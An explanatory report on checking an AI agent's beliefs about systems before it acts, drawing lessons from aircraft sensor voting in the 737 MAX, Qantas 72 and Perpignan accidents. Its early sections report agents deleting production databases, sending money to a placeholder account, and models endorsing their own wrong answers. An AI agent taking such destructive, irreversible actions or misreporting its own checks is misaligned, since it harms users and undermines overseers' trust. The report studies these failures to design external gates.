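# Independently Verifying an AI Agent's Beliefs About the World Before It Acts on Real Infrastructure

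## What it means to check an agent's picture of the world before it acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending payments, and software tools carry them out. Every action depends on assumptions about the system it will change. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete a test database, a disposable copy on which a team tries out changes. The agent believes that the identifier db-7f3 refers to the test copy. If it actually refers to the production database, which holds the customers' records, the command will delete those records. A coding agent did roughly this at the company PocketOS.

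Checking the belief independently means that, before the command runs, something other than the agent determines which database db-7f3 really is. Aircraft and process-plant engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a wrong airspeed reading can move a control surface and a wrong tank-level reading can move a valve, just as a wrong identifier can trigger a deletion.

### From observation to actuation

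The agent first observes the system by calling a tool that returns a text list of the team's databases. It uses the text to form a world-state belief, meaning whatever it takes to be true of the system it is about to change. It then decides to send the delete command. The decision changes the world in the next step, actuation, when the hosting provider's servers erase the data.

Safety engineers use the same loop to describe controllers in general. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a tutorial on a hazard analysis method, places a "process model" inside the controller and describes it as the controller's beliefs. The controller receives feedback from the process, and its control algorithm picks an action to send back. If the process model is false, even a faultless algorithm will pick the wrong action. A language-model agent also gets limited feedback. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes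 agents that interact with their environment only through text, API responses, and sparse signals, which leaves the environment's state implicit and hard to verify. The agent's belief about db-7f3 may appear only as an argument in the delete command.

A gate is a component outside the agent that must approve each action after the agent decides on it and before it takes effect. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) compares this position with the commit point of a transaction, after which undoing the operation takes a separate repair. The paper treats it as settled that a model should not authorise its own actions. It traces this principle to the reference monitor, a 1970s security design in which one trusted component mediates all access. A gate also needs a fallback for beliefs it cannot confirm, such as holding the action, reverting or asking a person. Stopping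 can also harm the user. In the paper's example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, a monitor then rightly halts the application because the letting agency demands too much personal data, and the user loses the deposit.

### Truth, permission and good sense

Three questions can arise at the gate: whether the belief behind the action is true, whether the agent has permission to act, and whether the action is a good idea. In the opening example, the engineer gave permission, and clearing out an old test copy is sensible. The only problem is that the agent's belief is false, and a permission check will miss that if the agent's credentials cover both databases.

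The reverse also happens. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a coding agent that is authorized to fix a storage overflow and does so by erasing the directory /production/database/. The path makes the contents clear, so the agent may have known what it was deleting. Its task is legitimate, but freeing space does not justify destroying the production database, and even thorough fact-checking would not prevent the deletion.

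Bhatia and Neuman point out that whether an action stays within a budget is a yes-or-no question that a system can settle afterwards, but no system can confirm whether the action matches what the user wanted, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. They would have systems report only an estimate of that match and be open about its uncertainty. Beliefs about the state of the world can be checked as the budget can, since db-7f3 either is the test copy or is not. The difficulty is getting the answer before the agent acts, from a source that does not share the agent's mistake. This report is about that difficulty and discusses permission and good sense only where they bear on it.

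### Five ways a belief goes wrong

- Never checked: the agent fills a gap with a guess. In a banking simulation that *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports, an agent sent money to the placeholder account UNKNOWN_IBAN.
- Stale: the reading was true when the agent took it. An agent sees that a data snapshot has passed validation, and the validation fails while the agent is still planning to publish it.
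- About the wrong object: the agent confirms that "orders" is a test database in one account, then deletes the "orders" database in another.
- A misread result: the tool answers correctly and the agent garbles the answer, like the shop assistant in Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, that announced 11 available T-shirt options when the tool's output gave a different count.
- A faulty source: a lookup breaks and silently returns nothing, and the agent concludes that the database has no users.

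None of these is rare. Barke and colleagues annotated 170 failed agent runs and traced 20.5% to 34.1% of them, depending on the setting, to misread tool output and another 2.6% to 17.8% to invented information. These are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how often agents misread things in general. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), two groups of errors appeared in 69.7% and 59.2% of failed runs, and their causes included trouble choosing the authoritative source and matching records to the right entity. In coding, *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found at least one tool call based on a false assumption in 43.9% of 4,398 runs. Many such calls fail with an error message, but a false belief is more dangerous when it triggers no error.

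Mazumder and Lia (2026) measured in *AgentCheck* how agents handle silent faults of this kind. They altered one tool response at a time across 120 scenarios and tested five agent configurations on them. When a tool timed out, refused access or otherwise failed visibly, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 scenarios out of 10 on average. When it returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or silently empty data, they passed between 4.2 and 5.2. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise treating the result as a hypothesis.

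### Redundancy, residuals and votes

Control engineers use hardware redundancy and analytical redundancy to catch bad readings. Hardware redundancy means measuring the same quantity with several sensors, such as two thermometers in one freezer. Analytical redundancy means checking a measurement against a value calculated from other measurements and a model. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines analytical redundancy as two or more ways of determining a variable, one of which uses a mathematical model of the process.

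The difference between the measured and the predicted value is the residual, which *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) writes as

r = y − ŷ

where y is the measurement and ŷ (y-hat) the prediction. A driver fills a 50-litre tank and covers 300 km in a car that burns 7 litres per 100 km. The tank should now hold 29 litres. If the gauge shows 28, the residual is −1 and nothing seems wrong. If it shows 12, the residual is −17, and either the tank leaks, the gauge sticks, or the model is off because the car was towing a caravan. The residual alone does not tell the driver which.

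The same arithmetic works for a belief about identity. If db-7f3 is the test copy, it should have no customer connections, so the residual is 340 when the gate counts 340 of them.

Real measurements are noisy, so residuals are rarely exactly zero, and someone must set a threshold above which a residual counts as a fault. In *Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Varga, 2019), the detector computes a magnitude θ from the residual and declares a fault when θ exceeds the threshold τ. Lowering τ causes more false alarms, and raising it causes more missed detections. At a gate, a false alarm rejects a true belief and blocks a harmless deletion, while a missed detection accepts a false belief and lets the agent delete the production database. On the HAKUTO-R moon lander, a comparison of this kind between a sensor reading and a prediction determined which altitude the software used.

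Setting every threshold low causes false alarms that wear people down, even though a blocked deletion does less harm than a lost database. Bhatia and Neuman warn that constant requests for confirmation train users to approve without reading. The choice of what the gate tests matters as much as how strict it is. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) changed database records after an agent read them and before it wrote to them. In 1,600 trials the change was harmless, such as an added audit note. A guard that blocked any write to a record whose version number had changed stopped 80% of these safe actions. A guard that tested the actual safety conditions stopped none of them, and neither guard let an unsafe write through. However, the second guard missed all five extra hazards that its conditions did not mention.

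With three or more readings, a voting rule can produce one value. If three clocks show 7:02, 7:03 and 4:15, the median is 7:02 and the broken clock does no harm. If each clock is wrong one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the median can be wrong only when at least two clocks are, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0003 for p = 0.01. That is about a thirtieth of the error rate of a single clock, but it requires the clocks to fail independently. If a shared cause, such as a power cut that resets all three clocks, has a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of a bad vote rises to about 0.0013, with most of the risk coming from the shared cause.

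Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024) describes how it defeats majority voting on aircraft. Ice can block several probes at once, or a maintenance crew can leave the covers on the Pitot tubes, which measure the air pressure used to calculate airspeed. If the failed sensors agree with each other, the vote can accept their wrong readings. The industry therefore installs sensors apart, makes them dissimilar, and uses analytical redundancy as a complement.

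### Why asking the agent again is weak evidence

The easiest check on db-7f3 is to ask the agent whether it is sure. A "yes" is evidence only to the extent that the agent is more likely to say it when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose a belief has a 90% chance of being true, and the agent confirms 95% of its true beliefs and 71% of its false ones. Its confirmation raises the probability from 90% to about 92%. A checker that also confirmed 95% of true beliefs but only 5% of false ones would raise it to above 99%.

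The 71% figure was measured in a distant field, medical imaging. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Hiding the first answer and having the models solve the question again did not help much. In 79.0% of cases, they gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. Larger models reading server logs will produce different numbers, but the same mechanism applies, because the same evidence and reasoning tend to lead to the same answer.

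Some of the weakness comes from where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge their own code less accurately within the conversation that produced it than in a new one. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in a user's message and in the model's own output, and 14 non-reasoning models were on average 64.5% less successful at recovering from the error when it was in their own output. Appending the word "Wait" closed most of that gap, but a good prompt may not be enough. When Tsui took errors that models had made unprompted and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

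Repeating the query to the same tool does not help if the tool is the problem. With Mazumder and Lia's weakest agent, automatic retries raised success on timeouts from 3 scenarios in 10 to all 10, but success on stale data stayed at 3 or 4. The agent's stated confidence cannot replace an independent check either. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it separated safe from unsafe proposals at close to chance, as expected when the decisive change was not visible to the model.

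### What makes a second source independent

The most direct remedy is to take a different measurement. Reading the label "test" a second time only repeats the first measurement, whereas a count of live connections would change if the label were wrong. Jin and colleagues got some improvement this way without changing the model. They reduced each disputed answer to a small visual distinction, had a fresh observer record it without seeing either candidate answer, and let that observation decide. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

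The data path also matters, because two dashboards that read from the same cache are really one source. The path should also bypass the agent. Zheng and colleagues tried a guard that compared the database's current version number with the one in the agent's proposal. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and unsafe writes got through on 4.9% of decisions. When the guard instead used the number that the surrounding software had recorded at the time of reading, no unsafe writes got through. *StateAct* (2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks on a computer. A separate checker receives the task instruction and access to the machine, but never the agent's history, plan or reasons for thinking it has finished. The checker tests a postcondition, something that should be true after the work, but a gate could test a precondition, something that must be true before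 it, under the same restriction.

It helps to have someone else write the check, because people and models tend to leave the same gaps in a check as in the work it covers. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs together with runtime checks, then changed the environment. In four of five domains, the agents' own checks missed at least half of the resulting failures. In the three of those domains where the outcome was visible, a simple outside rule that monitored the outcome missed only 7% to 9%. But authorship doesn't fully explain the misses. When Cao and colleagues told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures it missed in one arcade game fell from 69% to 6%.

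A second model is less useful as the author than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) suggests more independence, since the mistakes of three frontier models acting as judges overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding. Both results can hold because the first measures how often models give the same answer when both are wrong, while the second measures how often their errors coincide at all. A second model probably adds some information, and more if it sees the raw evidence instead of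 the first model's argument. Strong models make internally consistent mistakes, as *Variation in Verification* (2025) observes, and a checker that reads the reasoning tends to accept them.

Finally, the check must happen at a different time from the agent's own observation, as close to the action as possible. Even a correct reading from an independent instrument can become outdated before the command runs. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a check and the write that followed it, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same percentage as with no check. The guards that worked tested the record in the same database operation that changed it.

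## Boeing 737 MAX: acting on one sensor when two were fitted

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both aircraft, flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Each aircraft had a second sensor of the same kind, but the software never compared their readings.

### What the software did with the angle of attack

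The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The 737 measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, which swing to line up with the airflow. Other calculations also use these readings, and an engineer interviewed in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) says a faulty vane can corrupt the airspeed and altitude that the pilots see.

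The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found that near a stall and in hard manoeuvres these engines made the control column feel lighter than FAA rules allow. Boeing restored the required feel with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which works only in manual flight with the wing flaps up. When the angle of attack passes a threshold, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder. Each command moves the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command lasts about nine seconds.

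In the original design, a vane stuck at a high value could trigger this command repeatedly. Pilots counter unwanted stabilizer movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which issued another nose-down command five seconds later if the reading was still high. Each command moved the stabilizer a further increment from its current position. The FAA concluded that several commands could tilt the stabilizer too far for the pilots to counter with the control column alone.

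### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The first accident began with a sensor that a repair workshop had miscalibrated, according to the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. Mechanics installed the sensor on the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX, which then flew from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during take-off and ran for the whole flight. The software trimmed the nose down three times before the crew switched off the stabilizer's motor and continued to Jakarta. Mechanics there flushed the left-side air-pressure equipment and ran a ground test, which the aircraft passed with the faulty sensor still in place.

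The next morning the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, attributes the loss of control to the faulty sensor, the only one feeding MCAS. It lists nine contributing factors in all, several of them from the previous flight.

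The FAA concluded, partly from that earlier flight, that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the failure and handle it with existing procedures. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The evidence for its conclusion was thin, because only one crew had coped with the fault and the next crew to face it, in the same aircraft, had been unable to handle it.

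On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the left vane read 74.5 degrees and the right vane 15.3. The flight recorder captured four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabilizer. The crew ran the runaway-stabilizer checklist and switched off the electric trim, but found the manual trim wheel was not working. The aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off, and all 157 people on board died.

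The Ethiopian investigators' *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (EAIB, 2022) blamed the erroneous single-source input to MCAS. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, objected that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the agency also wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and engine thrust. The dispute affects how much blame falls on the pilots. It matters less for the design of a check, because comparing the vanes can reveal a fault without anyone knowing whether a vane is miscalibrated or broken.

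### How a single-sensor design passed certification

Aircraft engineers classify each failure by the severity of its consequences, and the class determines how thoroughly they must analyse it. Boeing classified unintended stabilizer movement by MCAS in normal flight as "Major", which is below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic". The Indonesian investigators found that the lower classification allowed a less rigorous analysis.

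Boeing's safety case also assumed that pilots would manage an unintended MCAS activation. EASA found that the accident crews did not react as assumed. They faced many alerts at once and lacked adequate training on how MCAS behaved. EASA judged that poorly validated assumptions like this one, together with weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessment, caused the company to miss the risk of relying on one sensor.

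The 737's old design probably made using one angle-of-attack vane the easy choice. Separate computers process the two vanes' signals, and no central unit collects both. EASA observed that each generation of the aircraft depended more on angle-of-attack data within this arrangement. Outside reviewers had little chance to notice the problem, since EASA did not learn during the original approval that MCAS was new or critical. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that an international panel found nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

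The MAX had software that compared the two vanes, but only to warn the pilots. It was supposed to display an AOA DISAGREE message when the readings differed by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Even a working message would not have stopped MCAS. The crew would still have had to connect the warning with the moving stabilizer and intervene in time, whereas a gate could have withheld the stabilizer command.

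### The repair

The FAA cleared a modified MAX to fly in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. The new software handles a high angle-of-attack reading in this order:

1. Each flight control computer receives the readings from both vanes.
2. If two readings marked valid differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. It also disables Speed Trim, a related function that adjusts the stabilizer when airspeed drifts, and a warning light comes on.
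3. If the readings agree within 5.5 degrees, the software takes the middle one of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result.
4. MCAS may then issue one nose-down command of at most 2.5 degrees. It cannot issue another until the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold, and using the trim switch no longer resets it.
5. If the stabilizer still moves too far from its position at the first activation, the software disables MCAS and Speed Trim. The limit leaves the pilots enough control to hold level flight with the column alone.

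Boeing set the threshold at 5.5 degrees to allow for small differences between the readings of working vanes, which come from manufacturing tolerances and from air flowing differently past the two sides of the nose. On the Ethiopian flight, the two vanes' readings differed by 59.2 degrees, more than ten times the threshold.

The middle-value rule in step 3 smooths out a flickering signal. If the right vane reads a steady 4 degrees, the previous result was 4, and the left vane jumps between 2 and 7, the middle value stays at 4. But the previous result came from the same two vanes, so it is not a third measurement. The output always lies between the two current readings. If one vane is correct and the other is 5 degrees off, the value that reaches MCAS can therefore be wrong by up to 5 degrees.

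In step 2, "valid" means that the electrical circuit works, not that the reading is correct. A bent or miscalibrated vane has a working circuit, so the unit that reads the vane still marks its false readings valid, and the comparison is there to catch them.

If a circuit fails, the unit withdraws the label and MCAS continues using only the other vane. Boeing said in a statement on the Indonesian report that MCAS would now turn on only if both sensors agreed, but that is not true in this case. The FAA accepted the exception because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a false reading from the remaining vane could cause only one limited command.

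Boeing also made the two flight control computers check each other's stabilizer commands. The standby computer repeats the active computer's calculation using the same input data and can block the active computer if their results differ for a total of one second. This protects against a faulty chip but not against a false vane reading, because both computers would calculate the same wrong command from it.

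### Two readings reveal a fault but not its location

Let α be the true angle of attack, and let e_L and e_R be the errors of the left and right vanes. The readings are

L = α + e_L and R = α + e_R

so their difference is

L − R = e_L − e_R

Subtracting one reading from the other cancels out the true angle, so a difference of 59.2 degrees proves that at least one vane is wrong by 29.6 degrees or more, but doesn't show which one. The difference would be the same if the left vane read 59.2 degrees too high or the right vane 59.2 degrees too low. Averaging doesn't help either, because the mean of the two Ethiopian readings is 44.9 degrees, far too high for an airliner climbing normally. The comparison also misses a common-mode failure that gives both vanes the same error. The limits in steps 4 and 5 restrict what MCAS can do even when a false reading passes the comparison.

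The difference between the two readings doesn't show which vane is wrong, so the safe response is for the software to stop acting on either. MCAS can safely stop because EASA's flight tests showed that the aircraft remains stable without it and can continue to a safe landing. Losing MCAS does reduce a required margin in how the controls feel to the pilots, in manoeuvres that airliners rarely fly.

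An aircraft cannot stop a function it needs to keep flying. Pilots need airspeed information for the rest of the flight, for example, and a bad vane corrupts that too. On the MAX, the crew had to use a checklist for unreliable airspeed to work out which side to trust, and EASA's simulator sessions confirmed that the original checklist created an excessive workload. A system that must keep operating through a sensor fault needs more evidence to identify the bad source. Airbus, for example, uses a third vane and a vote.

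The same distinction applies to an AI agent. If a gate finds conflicting evidence about db-7f3, it can hold the deletion until someone resolves the conflict, and the delay only ties up some disk space. But if the agent is halfway through restoring a failed payment service and two sources conflict about which server is healthy, holding the action prolongs the outage. In that case, the gate needs a third source, or a fallback that keeps the service partly running.

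### Finding the faulty vane

The European regulator, EASA, wanted more than a comparison that switches MCAS off and, according to FlightGlobal, asked Boeing to consider a third angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing studied this and declined. EASA accepted that adding one to the 737's old architecture would take significant engineering effort, and no formal rule required it. EASA instead agreed to improved monitoring of the two existing sensors and a manual switch for selecting the air data source, but acknowledged that the aircraft might still lose some speed-trim functions after a fault.

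US law and the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) use the term "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" for the upgrade. Boeing's engineers describe it as five software monitors that compare each vane's behaviour with what is expected in a particular situation. This is more modest than the name suggests, which is a third angle calculated from other measurements. A healthy vane swings briefly to a high value as the aircraft lifts off, then should read close to zero once the aircraft has gained speed. After a bird strike, a vane can jump to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

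These expected values help the software identify which vane is wrong, which the difference between the two readings cannot show. A vane with a constant error of 20 degrees would read about 20 when it should read near zero, whatever the other vane showed. The check is a simple form of analytical redundancy that takes its expected value from the phase of flight. The HAKUTO-R lander used a more elaborate prediction. When a monitor finds a fault, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an alert that names the left or right vane. They also get a switch to silence the stick shaker, as Canada's regulator had demanded.

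Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for angle-of-attack sensor failures and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every one. This is good evidence that the monitors catch familiar failures, though it is weaker if the engineers also used those cases to design the monitors. It provides little evidence about kinds of failure that have not yet occurred, and it does not show how often the monitors would reject a working sensor.

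The FAA certified the first model with the new system, the 737-10, on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the approval date sets the deadlines for the rest of the fleet: newly certificated aircraft must have the upgrade from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. European and Canadian regulators were still reviewing the 737-10 in early December 2026. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that Canada expected to finish early in 2027. Until the 2029 deadline, older MAX aircraft may keep flying with the 2020 repair, which can detect that the vanes disagree but leaves the crew to work out which one is wrong.

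## Airbus angle-of-attack voting: Qantas 72 and the Perpignan crash

Airbus airliners have three angle-of-attack sensors, so their computers can outvote a faulty one, which the 737 MAX's computers could not do with only two. In late 2008, this voting failed twice within eight weeks. On 7 October, one of the three data units on a Qantas A330 was faulty, and the aircraft pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring at least 119 people. On 27 November, two of the three sensors on an A320 froze in almost the same position, and the aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board.

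### How the A330 chose an angle of attack

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the Qantas flight, explains the voting algorithm. Each vane's reading reaches the flight controls through one of three data units, which also supply airspeed, altitude and other measurements. Three primary flight control computers each receive data from all three units. One computer, the master, calculates how far each control surface should move, and the others monitor it and can take over.

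The computers first decide which units to keep using. Every 40 milliseconds, they compare the three angle-of-attack readings with their median. If a reading stays further from the median than a set threshold for more than one second, the computers reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, without alerting the pilots. The one-second wait, called a persistence time, keeps the computers from rejecting a good unit over a momentary error. Permanent rejection stops an erratic unit from rejoining the vote whenever its readings briefly look normal, but it also keeps out any healthy unit that was wrongly rejected.

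Each computer then calculates a single value for flight control. For most quantities it uses the median, which a single wild reading cannot move far. For angle of attack, Airbus instead used the average of sensors 1 and 2 because of where the sensors are mounted. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two sides can read differently, and the median then always comes from the right-hand pair. If sensor 1 reads 3 degrees and sensors 2 and 3 read 5 and 5.2, the median is 5, while the average of sensors 1 and 2 is 4.

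Unlike a median, an average of two readings shifts by half the error when one of them is wrong. To protect against this, Airbus limited how quickly the average could change. Also, if sensor 1 or sensor 2 strayed too far from the median, the computer ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

The 1.2-second hold was longer than the one second a sensor had to be out of line before the computer rejected it. A sensor with a lasting fault would therefore have been rejected before the hold ended, and the computer could average the remaining sensor with sensor 3. A brief spike would have passed, so the computer could return to sensors 1 and 2. For this reason, when the hold ended, the computer accepted one fresh average without applying the rate limit or comparing the readings with the median. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value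 during a manoeuvre, and designed the algorithm to take a new value before a second hold could begin.

### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when data unit 1 began to send intermittent false values, marked as valid. The unit's processor was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another, so that some unrelated number arrived as an angle of attack. Two minutes later the spikes fell into a pattern that the algorithm could not handle. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in a simulation with these values, in degrees:

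| Time since first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3, the average |
| 0 seconds | false spike | 2.3 | 2.3, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6, a second spike | 2.3 | about 26, the unchecked average |
| About 1.6 seconds | about 2.3 | 2.3 | falling gradually from 26 |

The failure is in the third line, which averages 50.6 and 2.3 to get about 26. Each spike lasted less than a second, so the persistence time never ran out and the computers never rejected the unit. The other two units were working normally, so the median of the three readings at that moment would have been close to 2.3.

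An angle of 26 degrees would mean the aircraft was about to stall. Two automatic functions responded, one adding 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other 6. The rate limit was meant to keep out sudden false values, but once one got through, the limit slowed the return to the true value. The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold, yet the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

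The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. According to the ATSB, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, a more complicated series of at least four spikes caused a second, weaker one.

The A330 also had a check on the computers themselves. Each computer has two channels that make the same calculation, and separate teams wrote the software for each channel from one specification. About two seconds after the first pitch-down began, the monitoring channel of computer 1 detected that the elevator's position did not match its own calculation, and control of the elevator passed to computer 2. Computer 2 ran the same algorithm on the same corrupted data, and it was in control when the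 aircraft pitched down again. Using separate teams protects against coding mistakes but not against a flaw in the specification, which both teams will reproduce.

### Why testing missed the pattern

Airbus had added the hold to fix an earlier problem. It had started with the A320's algorithm, which had no hold. In December 1991, during a test flight of an A340, which shares the A330's flight control design, sensors 2 and 3 temporarily gave false readings and outvoted sensor 1, so the computers rejected the only correct source. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to deal with this, and the redesign introduced the weakness that appeared 17 years later. Regulators probably never discussed the change with Airbus at the time. EASA told the Australian investigators that a certifying authority would not usually look closely at a change of this kind unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

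Airbus's safety assessment had listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, caused by a falsely high angle of attack, and classified it as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". The assessment identified only one way this could happen, two data units being wrong at once, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could withstand them. In its experience a flight had very few spikes, if any, and the unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not mention repeated ones.

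The operating record was only weak evidence for that conclusion. The A330 and A340 flew more than 28 million hours with only this one known case, and the data units ran for over 128 million hours with three known occurrences of the spike fault. The ATSB judged that the design flaw fell within the accepted probability for a hazardous failure. But the flaw appears only when a rare fault produces spikes with particular timing, so almost none of those hours tested it.

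Airbus argued, correctly, that nobody can simulate every combination of inputs to such a complex system, but testers can use the algorithm's constants to choose which ones to try. A tester who knows that the hold lasts 1.2 seconds can inject two spikes and vary the gap between them from 40 milliseconds to 2 seconds in 40-millisecond steps, which takes 50 runs for each spike length. Some of those runs would have put a spike at the end of the hold. This test is easy to propose in hindsight, but testers can apply the same reasoning in advance to any voting algorithm that uses a delay, stores past values or rejects inputs.

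Software that checks an AI agent's beliefs will often remember earlier readings in this way. Suppose a gate keeps its last good count of connections to db-7f3 while a lookup is failing, then accepts the first new count without comparing it with anything. Testing each reading on its own will not reveal the problem, so the tester has to replay sequences of readings, including faults that come and go at the gate's time limits.

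After the accident, Airbus issued procedures for crews and then redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm so that repeated spikes from one unit could not cause the same kind of accident. It also reviewed how the computers handled other data and found some weaknesses, none significant, that arose only when one of the three units was already unavailable. The manufacturer of the data units modified them to detect transmission errors better, although nobody established what had triggered the fault.

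### Perpignan: when the majority is wrong

The A320 that crashed near Perpignan was about to go back to Air New Zealand at the end of its lease to XL Airways Germany. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before the handover. Two German pilots flew it, with an Air New Zealand pilot in the observer's seat. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces BEA's detailed timeline and findings.

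Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage with fresh water but did not protect the angle-of-attack sensors as the cleaning procedure required. Water entered sensors 1 and 2. It froze at cruising altitude because, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft heats the external vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies. The vanes stuck within about two minutes of each other at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal angles for cruising flight.

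Voting does not protect against this. The median of 3.8, 4.2 and any third number lies between 3.8 and 4.2. If the aircraft slows down and sensor 3 correctly reads 15 degrees, the median is 4.2 and the healthy sensor is the outlier. The French investigators found that the monitoring system did not warn the crew because the two sensors had stuck at almost the same time and angle. The automatic stall protections could not work with those readings.

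The speed display was misleading for the same reason. In steady level flight, lift equals weight:

W = ½ ρ V² S C(α)

where W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C(α) the lift coefficient, which grows with the angle of attack α until the wing stalls. A computer can use this relation to work out the speed at which the aircraft would reach a limiting angle α_lim:

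V_lim = V √( C(α) / C(α_lim) )

If α is frozen and the flaps stay where they are, the square root is a constant. Suppose it is 0.8. At 180 knots the display shows a limit of 144 knots, and at 120 knots it shows 96. As the aircraft slows, the limit falls too, so the aircraft never appears to reach it. The French investigators reported that the displayed limits were too low and fell in proportion to airspeed.

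The aircraft flew for about 40 minutes with the frozen sensors before anything went wrong. The crew then set out to test the protections that the ice had disabled. The test consists of slowing down until the protections intervene, and Airbus's manual for such flights specifies an altitude of about 14,000 feet. An air traffic controller had earlier refused the crew's request for manoeuvres because the flight plan did not allow for them, and the crew had been improvising since. They fitted the test into their approach to Perpignan, starting at about 4,000 feet and levelling off at 3,000. The two German pilots had no specific training for this kind of flight. The Air New Zealand pilot had practised the programme in two simulator sessions but had never carried out such a flight.

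The test programme gave the crew a check that did not depend on the vanes, because it listed minimum speeds by aircraft weight. Calling out the right speed would have told them when to stop, but nobody did. The aircraft slowed through its minimum of 107 knots while the pilots waited for the protections to activate, and the stall warning sounded at 99 knots, triggered by sensor 3, the only one still working.

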